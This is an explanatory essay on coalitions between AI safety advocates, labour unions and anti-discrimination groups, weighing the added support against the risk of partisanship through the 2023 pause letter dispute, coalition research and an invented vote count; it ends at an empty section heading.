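# Alliances between AI safety advocates and anti-discrimination and labour groups, and the risk of being seen as partisan

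## AI safety, anti-discrimination and labour groups: aims and past disputes

Several kinds of organisation campaign for stricter rules on artificial intelligence (AI), for different reasons. AI safety advocates mainly want to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Anti-discrimination groups oppose automated systems that treat people worse because of their race, sex or similar traits, and related harms such as surveillance. Labour groups defend workers against job loss and software used to manage, monitor or fire them. All of them face opposition from large technology companies, and some now lobby together, mostly in the United States and Britain.

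An alliance offers AI safety advocates more members, votes, and credibility with people who distrust technologists, all of which they are short of. But American unions and civil rights organisations mostly side with Democrats, so Republicans who see them allied with AI safety advocates may conclude that AI safety is a Democratic cause and oppose it for that reason. The prospective allies also worry about lending their name to people whose priorities many of them have publicly attacked.

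### What the groups want and whom they speak for

AI safety advocates worry about catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Existential risk is narrower and covers only extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) gives the usual argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Engineers may soon build machines that far exceed people in the skills needed to gain power. These machines may pursue their goals at human expense unless someone makes sure those goals are in line with human values.

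The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 staff, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is a non-profit that does both research and advocacy. Such groups claim to act for humanity as a whole, but unlike unions they have donors and newsletter readers (some 70,000 readers for FLI) rather than members. The Musk Foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is the best-known list of what these groups want from governments. It calls for a moratorium on training the most powerful systems if companies will not pause by themselves. It also calls for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, audits, liability for harm, and public money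 for safety research.

Anti-discrimination groups focus on what automated systems already do. One concern is algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats a group worse without justification. A bank's software may do this if it marks down loan applicants because of their postcode. Some of these organisations are research institutes, such as the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the AI Now Institute. Others, such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, bring together older civil rights organisations. The research institutes, too, have no mass membership and depend largely on grants. These groups speak for the people affected by automated systems, including benefit claimants, migrants, gig workers and people whom the police profile. The AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*, a joint statement from 2023, summarises their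 demands. It calls on governments to enforce the laws that already apply to AI, require independent testing, give people redress and let regulators punish offenders, rather than rely on voluntary promises from companies.

Labour groups are by far the largest. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, represents 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers, and the TUC, its British counterpart, represents 48 unions with 5.5 million. Unions get most of their money from members' dues, so they depend less on foundations and rich donors than the other groups do. They fear production quotas set by algorithms, surveillance, and machines that take over whole occupations. In its set of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AFL-CIO asks for worker input from the research stage through to the bargaining table, and for enforcement strong enough to deter employers from breaking the rules.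 The first of its eight principles, according to ADMIN Magazine's *AFL-CIO Develops Worker-Centric Approach to AI*, is stronger labour rights and wider collective bargaining, a demand absent from the pause letter. Unions also oppose pre-emption, a federal law or order that stops US states from making or enforcing their own rules. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reported union leaders' objections to a White House plan for Congress to overturn state AI regulations.

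When the AFL-CIO launched its principles, the president of its Massachusetts branch accused Donald Trump and J. D. Vance of letting technology executives "bulldoze" workers' rights. At the same launch, the head of California's union federation called unregulated AI an "existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". This is close to the language of AI safety advocates, though she was arguing for labour protections. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports that working people trust unions more than either party on AI. The finding may well be right, though a union federation would be unlikely to publish the opposite result.

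### Coalitions, campaigns and party cues

A coalition is a set of organisations that remain separate but act together on at least one demand. A single-issue campaign makes one demand, such as a halt to training larger models. A multi-issue campaign combines several causes in its platform, so someone who supports one cause has to campaign alongside supporters of the others.

In spring 2026 a coalition that included labour, anti-discrimination and AI safety groups wrote to Congress. The signatories of the letter, printed in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), include the AFL-CIO, the Leadership Conference, the research institute Data & Society and three organisations from the AI safety side: FLI, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. They want a federal law that sets minimum protections for workers' rights, which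 states may exceed. They raise discrimination, privacy and economic security, but do not mention extinction or loss of control.

The letter's politics are mixed. Its signatories cite polls in which 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans favour new AI regulations, but they also accuse the Trump administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs" and address a specific request to a commission of House Democrats. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. Two months earlier, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with FLI on protecting families from harmful AI companion apps. An organisation can evidently keep allies in both parties for a while, but it is less clear how long it can do so once its co-signatories attack one of them.

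A party cue is a signal from a politician or party to supporters about what position to take. Most voters have no settled view on whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI, so when a president they like signs an order against state AI laws, as Trump did in December 2025, they can easily form one by adopting his position. If enough people decide this way, the issue becomes one party's cause, meaning that voters or legislators take sides mainly because they link it with a party. This has happened if people would change their minds about a rule on learning that the other party had proposed it. Lopsided support alone is not enough evidence, because Democrats might favour a rule more than Republicans do simply because they trust regulators more.

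### How the dispute became public in 2023

Specialists had argued for years over whether to worry more about present or future harms from AI. The argument reached the newspapers with FLI's pause letter, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and two of the most eminent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By 5 May, the letter had 27,565 signatures.

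The first work in the letter's footnotes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell that warned of harms from ever larger language models. FLI had cited them as support for the letter, but they did not want to be associated with it. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

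On 31 March the four published a joint reply through DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, and said they had proposed them first. But they objected to talk of "powerful digital minds", which they argued exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They traced such talk to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Meanwhile, they said, companies were exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. The four asked for laws that force developers to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for their products' output. They also wanted migrants, artists, gig workers and content moderators to have a say, and did not think academics with financial ties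 to Silicon Valley should decide for them.

DAIR replied that FLI's letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which is a little harsh. In the letter, FLI asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and whether people should automate away all the jobs. It also called for liability for harm caused by AI, but it didn't mention discrimination. FLI addressed discrimination on the day of DAIR's reply, in its list of questions and answers. It said that bias, harm to workers and concentrated economic power were deeply concerning, that it had backed measures against them, and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

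Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a shorter statement. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. More than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions the importance of dealing with harms that people already feel, but the statement itself does not. Critics such as Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that making extinction a priority would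 divert attention from those harms. The executives' signatures probably did as much damage as the wording, because they gave people who already suspected that extinction talk served the companies more reason to think so.

Unions joined the dispute that autumn over who was invited to the AI Safety Summit, which the British government was holding at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its organiser, Matt Clifford, said the small venue limited attendance to 100 people, as Verdict reported in *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, which the TUC had coordinated with two digital rights groups. They called the summit a closed-door event that focused too much on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now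 seek to shape the rules". The signatories included the AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute.

Some of the few civil society groups that were admitted made a similar complaint. In a joint statement published by the AI Now Institute, they wrote that they could not represent all the communities that AI affects. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the two camps already overlapped more than the headlines suggested. Both documents present action on today's harms as groundwork for managing later ones, and neither dismisses future dangers outright, so AI safety advocates can agree with part of them.

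### What each side holds against the other

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected the grievances of both camps in *Views on AI aren't binary*. The subject was sensitive enough that they withheld some references to protect individuals and thanked their helpers without naming them.

Critics say that AI safety advocates neglect people whom AI harms now, and that this is easy for them because they are mostly white, male, highly educated and affluent, and so unlikely to be among those harmed. They also say the evidence is weak, because advocates assign probabilities to catastrophes that nobody has observed, rely on loose comparisons with nuclear weapons, and often do not explain how an AI system would kill everyone. Critics add that fear of all-powerful AI helps the companies that sell it, because it makes their products seem impressive and attracts investors. They say this fear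 may also lead governments to regulate hypothetical systems instead of those already on sale.

AI safety advocates reply that the critics rarely engage with their argument and instead dismiss it as a fetish, a religion or science fiction. They argue that losing control of AI, if there is a real chance of it, would do far more harm than biased software does, and that this harm would fall on the same disadvantaged people along with everyone else. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whom Häggström quotes, ranks the danger of machines displacing humans above bias and discrimination, but says society must urgently confront those too.

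Häggström adds that the hostility is lopsided. He expected each camp to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He says his own sympathies are with the safety side, and he signed the pause letter, so his sample of conversations is not neutral. His observation may still be right, and it has an innocent explanation, which is that people complain more about a contest for attention when they think they are losing it.

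### Why many researchers call the division false

Bristow and colleagues argue that the two camps are caricatures which the media and the participants have inflated. People disagree about how fast AI will progress, whether companies should release their models openly, and whether a race between countries is inevitable, among other things, and someone's answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Investors, security specialists, open-source developers and people who want to speed AI up all have a stake but fit neither caricature, and unions do not fit well either. The two camps also agree on much, including that companies do not take responsibility seriously enough, that regulation is necessary, and that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo.

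On the paper's own account, though, "false" goes somewhat too far. It traces the dispute to a disagreement about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. One camp thinks this will happen eventually if development continues, and the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Their views on urgency, money and the other side's good faith follow from that. The camps also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. An alliance doesn't have to settle either question, provided its demands make sense under both answers.

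Bristow and colleagues also worry about sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions line up into two opposed blocs, making it easier for each side to stereotype the other. People with unexpected combinations of views hold sorting back, because nobody can put their agreement down to loyalty, so it carries weight. In 2024, Bristow and colleagues could still find people on both left and right who took uncontrollable AI seriously, and others on both who did not. They inferred that the dispute had not yet become wholly partisan, and warned that it might.

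### How rarely safety and ethics researchers write together

Roytburg and Miller (2026) made one large attempt to measure the split in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% matched only safety keywords, about 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. To see who works with whom, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

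Of those ties, 83.1% ran within one field. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, they did not get a share that high, so chance is a poor explanation. However, 51% of these authors count as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists. Keywords are a crude test, and a single stray match can put someone in that group, but many researchers still seem to deal with both sets of problems.

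The study's abstract says that just 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the fields, but the table of results counts authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authorship that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When the field labels are shuffled, the share is 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in any research network write with many others, and it tells us little about safety and ethics in particular. Another measure shows the distance between the fields better. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, which is a real but fairly modest gap.

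Co-authorship can show roughly how many researchers have worked with colleagues in both fields. Those people matter to an alliance because someone has to vouch for each side to the other when they quarrel. Co-authorship does not show whether researchers read each other's work, respect each other or vote the same way. The study covers conference papers, so it also leaves out nearly everyone who runs a campaign, and it has no category for unions. Organisations whose staff have never written a paper together can still sign a joint letter, as FLI, Data & Society and the AFL-CIO did in 2026. To do so, they need a demand that each can defend to its own supporters.

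## Weighing the support an alliance brings against the support it costs

Campaigning beside a union or a civil rights organisation may hurt AI safety advocates, even when their demand is one that everyone can defend. Legislators notice who signed a letter as well as the demands in it, and some have spent their careers fighting the signatories. Whether an alliance is worthwhile depends on how many supporters the ally brings, how many it drives away, and whether a law can pass without those it drives away. Nobody knows these numbers, so advocates mostly argue from guesses.

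### The case for a broad base

AI safety advocates can't bring many people to a protest. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred joined Stop the AI Race, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Most were men and nearly all were white. Their opponents include Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded by venture capitalists and AI executives. Super PACs are US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The network has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million.

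Alex McCoy, who runs work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and influence. He thinks AI safety advocates must ally with groups that have power of their own. Unions are the obvious candidates, because their members vote in every state and can strike. McCoy's job is to build such alliances, so one would expect him to favour them, but the industry does have more resources than the advocates.

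An ally can also vouch for AI safety advocates to people who distrust them. In 2024, researchers asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what mistakes their community was making, and insularity was one of the main complaints. Daniel Filan, one of the 17, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect something was wrong. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI risk, grew up in India and asks how a movement without people like him would know what he needs. A union leader who says AI companies need outside control doesn't face these suspicions.

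In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to ordinary people, says AI safety advocates should "take side roads" through worries about children, jobs and data centres. McCoy calls such worries symptoms of a disease, which he sees as a small group of investors and executives whom nobody holds to account. He says AI safety advocates have been fighting the same thing from another angle.

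The appeal to a common opponent is attractive because it doesn't depend on AI systems ever becoming superhuman. If the same few companies cause present harms and may cause a future catastrophe, rules that bind them help with both. But people who share an opponent can want different things from it. A law requiring banks to test their lending software for bias would not stop AI companies from training ever larger models, and a halt to training would not fix biased lending software already in use. Some AI safety advocates also have friends or former colleagues at the companies. Felix De Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US complained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) that part of the community still sorts AI companies into good guys and bad guys. Advocates who see some of the companies as good will dislike a campaign against all of them.

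Supporters of a broad base also point to the record of quiet lobbying. Insiders helped win President Biden's executive order on AI in 2023 and safety testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Trump administration then rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. A large base might not have saved either measure, but politicians find it easier to repeal a rule when no organised group of voters will punish them for it.

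### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, makes the best case on the other side in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He thinks stricter rules already have more public support than advocates know how to use, and he worries that advocates will damage this support by trying to organise it.

Leicht first argues that researchers do not yet know which policies would make advanced AI safe, and that the answer changes with the technology. A few years ago, advocates might have built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around strict rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. He thinks either demand would be unworkable today. A small group of experts can drop an outdated demand within weeks, but members of a mass movement often treat such a change as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts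 to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, whereas nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction from AI has fallen.

The AI safety movement is open to capture if its leaders cannot explain what people should demand about superhuman AI. Members will then turn to neighbouring causes with simpler demands, such as fighting discrimination, protecting the environment or opposing big business. Politicians can respond to the general feeling that someone should regulate AI by passing popular laws that do little about catastrophic risk.

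Leicht also fears that organisers will make real support look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits popular opposition, which reached them through figures such as the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, and he thinks it worked because it looked spontaneous. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organising populists on the right, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the calls to senators as paid for.

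His last objection is guilt by association. Most people know little about AI safety, so a loud protest may be the first they hear of it, and opponents will pin its worst moments on researchers who had nothing to do with it. The Center for AI Safety learned this when it hired Sherman to run its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the companies' laboratories down. (He said he regretted the wording.)

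McCoy replies that this is a kind of anti-politics, because Congress will legislate on AI anyway and the groups that take part will decide what the law contains. Transformer adds a good answer to the fear of losing control of the agenda. Extinction is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so an alliance may be the only way to get legislators to consider it. Even then, the issue might not survive negotiations, since an ally whose members care least about extinction has every reason to give it up first when a senator offers a compromise.

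Leicht's objections apply less to an alliance with existing groups than to a new mass movement. The charge of manufactured support is much weaker, because unions had members long before anyone funded AI safety, and they fund themselves. The risk of association is also smaller than it looks, since Sherman's remarks came from inside the AI safety camp, and unions and civil rights organisations have far more practice at keeping protests orderly. Leicht objects to bringing everyone together under an AI safety banner, but he recommends narrow organisations that speak for one group on one issue, and he names labour as a suitable field. A union that campaigns on AI at work fits that advice.

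An alliance with a large partner may carry a greater risk of capture than a new movement would. If the AFL-CIO and the far smaller Future of Life Institute negotiate together, senators will know that the AFL-CIO's objections count for more. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstand the situation. He cited the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

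De Simone's group partly solves this problem by welcoming people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they accept its proposals, chiefly a pause. This keeps its demand from being diluted, but most unions want something else, so the group gives up many of the extra supporters who made an alliance attractive. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks a shared goal can hold very different groups together, as the aim of limiting global warming did for climate campaigners. She suggests that critics of AI meet regularly to look for one, though she is not sure they would find it.

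An alliance also makes it harder for the public to learn why people fear losing control of AI, because audiences don't hear about that fear when campaigners give speeches about biased hiring software. Some AI safety advocates think only drastic measures would be enough, such as an international agreement to stop training the most powerful systems. Legislators are unlikely to accept such measures unless they understand the fear behind them. Advocates who want smaller steps, such as audits or protection for whistleblowers, lose less by talking about other issues.

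### When an ally becomes a second cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid, and those who dislike her views on zoning will start to doubt her astronomy.

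The essayist accepts that AI safety advocates who want treaties and regulation cannot avoid politics, but distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, which the goal itself requires, from "hobby" politics, which is everything else. The essay advises organisations to take no positions outside AI safety, people in public roles to keep their other causes to themselves, and the movement to seek champions in both parties. It relies on the example of environmentalism, which lost Republican support despite its universal message.

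The distinction applies separately to each position that advocates take alongside an ally. Opposing pre-emption with the AFL-CIO is load-bearing if states are the most likely source of safety laws. Endorsing the federation's wider programme on collective bargaining is a second cause, even if the programme is good. But allies expect favours in return. A union that has spent money on a safety bill may reasonably ask for a signature on a labour bill, and an organisation that always refuses will find fewer partners next time. Advocates who want to follow the essay's advice would do well to tell potential allies before accepting their help.

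One reader commented on the essay that avoiding the left had been a mistake. The reader argued that safety-minded people who had spent more time among critics of big business would have been warier of joining AI companies and would have opposed them from outside. The reader also called people on the left the natural allies, because they already want to restrain the industry. Another reader answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes them odd allies for people who fear that AI will become too capable.

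The essayist's answer rested on who holds power. Republicans hold the presidency until at least 2029, and some of them, such as Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis, already worry about AI. Much of the disagreement over allies comes from differing views of how soon AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years cannot wait for a friendlier government, while someone who expects them in twenty years can accept losing Republican support for now, though it may be hard to win back.

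### One word with several meanings

Partners can also use the same word to mean different things. By early 2024, people were using "AI safety" for the risk of extinction, for biased lending, and for whether image generators drew a diverse range of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn of extinction from AI, objected to this in an interview for *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024). He said that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and that they need different names because people solve them in different ways. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also asked for precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

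Part of this worry was about party politics. Someone who attended a meeting of the committee that advised the White House on AI told Albergotti that a wide definition of AI safety mixes contested subjects, such as content moderation, with the danger of biological weapons, on which the parties hardly differ. Conservatives might then associate "AI safety" with "woke AI". This concern was plausible, because at about that time Google's Gemini had produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black.

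Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the narrow definition of safety was the new one. She said that academic researchers and company staff had worked on safe algorithms for years and had always used the term broadly, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had narrowed it to technical problems with future systems. She added that several of the broader issues, including teenagers' mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers, have some support in both parties. This last point is more useful here, because it suggests that AI safety advocates could take up some present harms without losing many Republicans. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on bias were widening the term to kill efforts to prevent extinction. He offered no evidence, and people who already called their work safety had an obvious reason to keep doing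 so.

In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance that depends on a word its members understand differently. Between 2008 and 2018 he asked about thirty people what they meant by consciousness. Nearly all of them valued it, but he counted 17 different meanings, from introspection to the sense of balance, and more than 80% of those he told about the other answers seemed surprised. The people he asked could all agree that "consciousness matters" because each could give the word their own meaning. Critch concluded that such an alliance grows because of the confusion, and that its members then resist attempts to define the word because a definition would split them into smaller groups.

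Critch's interviews were informal and he reported them from memory, which readers criticised. They are weak evidence about consciousness, but the idea doesn't depend on them. He listed "safety" and "fairness" as other possible cases, though he declined to argue for them there.

Suppose that three organisations sign a statement that companies must prove their AI is safe before they sell it. The AI safety group takes "safe" to mean that the system will not escape human control. The civil rights group takes it to mean that the system will not turn people down for a job because of their race, and the union that it will not injure workers or dismiss them without appeal. The three can agree on the statement until a committee has to define "safe" in a bill. The industry can then offer regular bias tests if the committee drops the rules on dangerous capabilities. The civil rights group would count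 that deal as a victory, while the AI safety group would have helped to bring about its own defeat.

In *Conflationary Alliances*, an introduction to his essays, Critch describes a constant tension between clarifying a word and keeping together an alliance whose members use it to mean different things. He tries not to build an alliance on such a word unless he is willing to say openly that its meanings differ and that each deserves attention. Partners can also choose an unambiguous demand. A union lawyer and someone who fears extinction would understand "Remove the clause that overrides state AI laws" the same way, even if they hope for different state laws afterwards.

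### An invented vote count

Suppose a chamber has 100 members, 53 from party A and 47 from party B. A safety bill has 46 votes, 32 from A and 14 from B. Its sponsors then ally with a group that A likes and B dislikes. The bill gains 16 votes from A and loses 6 from B, which brings its total to 56.

If 51 votes are enough to pass a bill, the alliance has turned a failing bill into law. In the US Senate, however, most bills need 60 votes to end debate before the final vote, so 56 is too few. Even if all 53 members of A agreed, the bill would need 7 votes from B. The sponsors still have 8 votes from B, so they could reach 60, but only by winning over four of the five members of A who oppose the bill, and these are presumably the hardest to persuade.

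The result depends heavily on how many votes the alliance loses in B, as this table shows. The gain in A stays at 16 throughout.

| Votes lost in B | Votes from A and B | Total | 51-vote rule | 60-vote rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 + 14 | 62 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 48 + 12 | 60 | Passes | Passes |
| 6 | 48 + 8 | 56 | Passes | Fails |
| 11 | 48 + 3 | 51 | Passes | Fails |
| 12 | 48 + 2 | 50 | Fails | Fails |

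If the bill needs a simple majority, the sponsors can lose 11 of their 14 supporters in B and still pass it. If it needs 60 votes, they can lose only two without gaining votes in A, and if they lose more than seven, the bill fails even with every vote in A.

Even so, the bill ends with more than its original 46 votes in every row. This is a problem for opponents of alliances, who sometimes write as if any loss in the other party settled the matter. Their better argument is that the sponsors could have used the same effort differently. A campaign that courted both parties and gained only nine votes in A and five in B would have won 14 new supporters instead of 16, but with no losses it would have 41 + 19 = 60 votes, which is enough.

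The example also favours the alliance in one respect, because the ally's friends are in the majority. In the Senate elected in 2024, the party closer to the unions was in the minority, with 47 seats including the independents who sit with it. If all 47 supported a bill, it would need 13 Republicans to reach 60 votes, and four to reach 51. If the president vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. That is 67 senators if all of them vote, including at least 20 Republicans.

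The model treats legislators as either for or against the bill, which leaves out salience, or how much attention the issue gets. If hardly anyone is watching, a member of B may not care who supports the bill. The model also leaves out intensity. A senator who votes yes may do nothing else for the bill, while one angry opponent can hold it up for months. Allies will also usually want changes to the bill, so the 56 votes may be for a version that AI safety advocates value less than the original.

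Later elections are perhaps the most important omission. Suppose that six seats change hands, so that A has 47 and B has 53, and that the same share of each party supports the bill as before. With the alliance and its six lost votes, the bill would have about 43 supporters in A and nine in B. Those 52 votes would be enough to pass it by a simple majority if it came to a vote. But B now decides which bills come to a vote, and only nine of its 53 members want this one, compared with about 16 without the alliance. Neither group would be large enough to sway B's leaders by numbers alone, but 16 members could put more pressure on them than nine.

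### How diverse coalitions fare in practice

Political scientists who study lobbying coalitions have found, on the whole, that variety helps more reliably than size. Geoff Lorenz examined more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, using records of which interest groups had publicly supported or opposed each one. He summarises the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* (2018). Committees were more likely to take up a bill whose supporters came from many different industries and causes, a difference he calls substantial. All else equal, large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones. Campaign contributions from the supporting interests made no detectable difference.

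Lorenz thinks committee chairs have little time and don't want to waste it on bills that will die later. Varied support is a sign that a bill can survive, because the groups behind it have ties to legislators in many districts. The advantage of varied support grew when different parties controlled different parts of the government and a bill had to please more people to become law. In his example, the Republican tax cuts of 2017, more organisations opposed the bill than supported it, but the supporters represented a wider range of interests, and the bill passed.

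This is somewhat encouraging for AI safety advocates, because a union and a civil rights organisation would add variety to a coalition of research institutes. But Lorenz measured whether committees considered a bill, and many bills that clear a committee never become law. He also measured variety of interests rather than of party leanings, so a coalition could count as diverse even if all its members leaned towards the same party.

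Maraam Dwidar examined this difference in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), which covers nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies invite comments on a draft rule before issuing the final version, so she used software to compare the wording of coalitions' comments with that of the final rules, and took more shared text to mean more influence. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), she explained that Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) would be organisationally diverse, while the ACLU working with the National Rifle Association would be bipartisan. Agencies favoured organisationally diverse coalitions, by a margin she called striking, but she found no such advantage for bipartisan ones.

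This finding does not show that AI safety advocates can ignore Republicans. Agency officials are not elected, so they risk less than a senator does by helping a group that one party's voters dislike. Shared wording is also an imperfect measure of influence, because an agency may already have planned the change a coalition recommended. The finding is more useful to advocates who want to influence how an agency applies an existing law than to those who need 60 Senate votes for a new one.

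Diverse coalitions don't do better on every issue, either. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) followed 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. On issues that many lobbyists were working on, diverse coalitions got what they wanted significantly more often than uniform ones, but on quieter issues they did worse. Junk's explanation is that when an issue is fiercely contested, policymakers are wary of decisions that lack broad support, and unlike partners have more reason to overcome the difficulty of working together. On issues that get little attention, the partners still face that difficulty but don't benefit from their diversity.

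Dwidar found the opposite pattern for salience, with coalitions gaining more influence over agencies on issues that attracted little attention. The two results are compatible because elected politicians and agency officials respond to different pressures. Junk also compared diverse coalitions with uniform ones, while Dwidar's finding concerns coalition influence more generally. AI has now drawn many lobbyists and a lot of election money, so in Congress it looks more like the crowded issues on which Junk's diverse coalitions did well, though a technical standard at an agency may be different.

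Two studies examine groups that, like AI safety advocates, have little power of their own. Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) covers advocates for poor people in the years before the American welfare reform of 1996. They worked with varied partners to pool different resources and send legislators information, and they chose different partners for different issues. Their influence over parts of the bill did not stop the final law from ending the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families. In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2022), Dwidar found that groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor did not gain influence simply by working in coalitions, but did gain it when the coalition was organisationally diverse or had money.

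Cohen, Struthers and colleagues found that letters of support from smaller and less politically active groups raised a bill's chances of passing committee, particularly when the writers differed from one another. This fits Leicht's preference for many narrow organisations. Working with small groups also has fewer drawbacks for AI safety advocates than an alliance with a partner that could take over the campaign.

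None of these studies shows that adding a partner causes success, because groups choose their coalitions. A union that cares about its reputation may join only when a bill already looks likely to pass. The bill's good prospects would then have attracted diverse support, rather than resulted from it. The bias can also run the other way. If sponsors seek unlikely partners only when a bill is in trouble, diverse coalitions would look less effective than they are. Researchers can control for a bill's subject or its sponsor's seniority, but not for everything a lobbyist knows when deciding whether to join.

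They also don't measure the risk that worries Leicht and the essayist most, that people who dislike an ally may turn against the cause for years. Jesse Crosson, who is writing a book on interest groups with Lorenz and Xander Furnas, describes how this can begin. He explained in Niskanen Center's *Counterproductive Interest Group Polarization* that groups increasingly take positions outside their own fields to keep their party's coalition united, which prevents the wider coalitions they need to pass laws. According to *Politicizing Pluralism*, a draft chapter on the same subject, groups feel the most pressure to choose a party when they work on issues that the parties use to distinguish themselves. AI safety advocates who join a coalition before AI becomes such an issue may find it easier to refuse requests for support on other matters.

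Members may also contribute more to a coalition that includes allies of both parties. Heaney and Leifeld (2018), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may contribute more to a coalition with partisan variety if they take that variety as a sign that the coalition will succeed. A union might therefore put more staff and money into a safety bill that a conservative organisation also backs, provided that the union's members can tolerate the alliance.

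## Finding common demands with anti-discrimination groups

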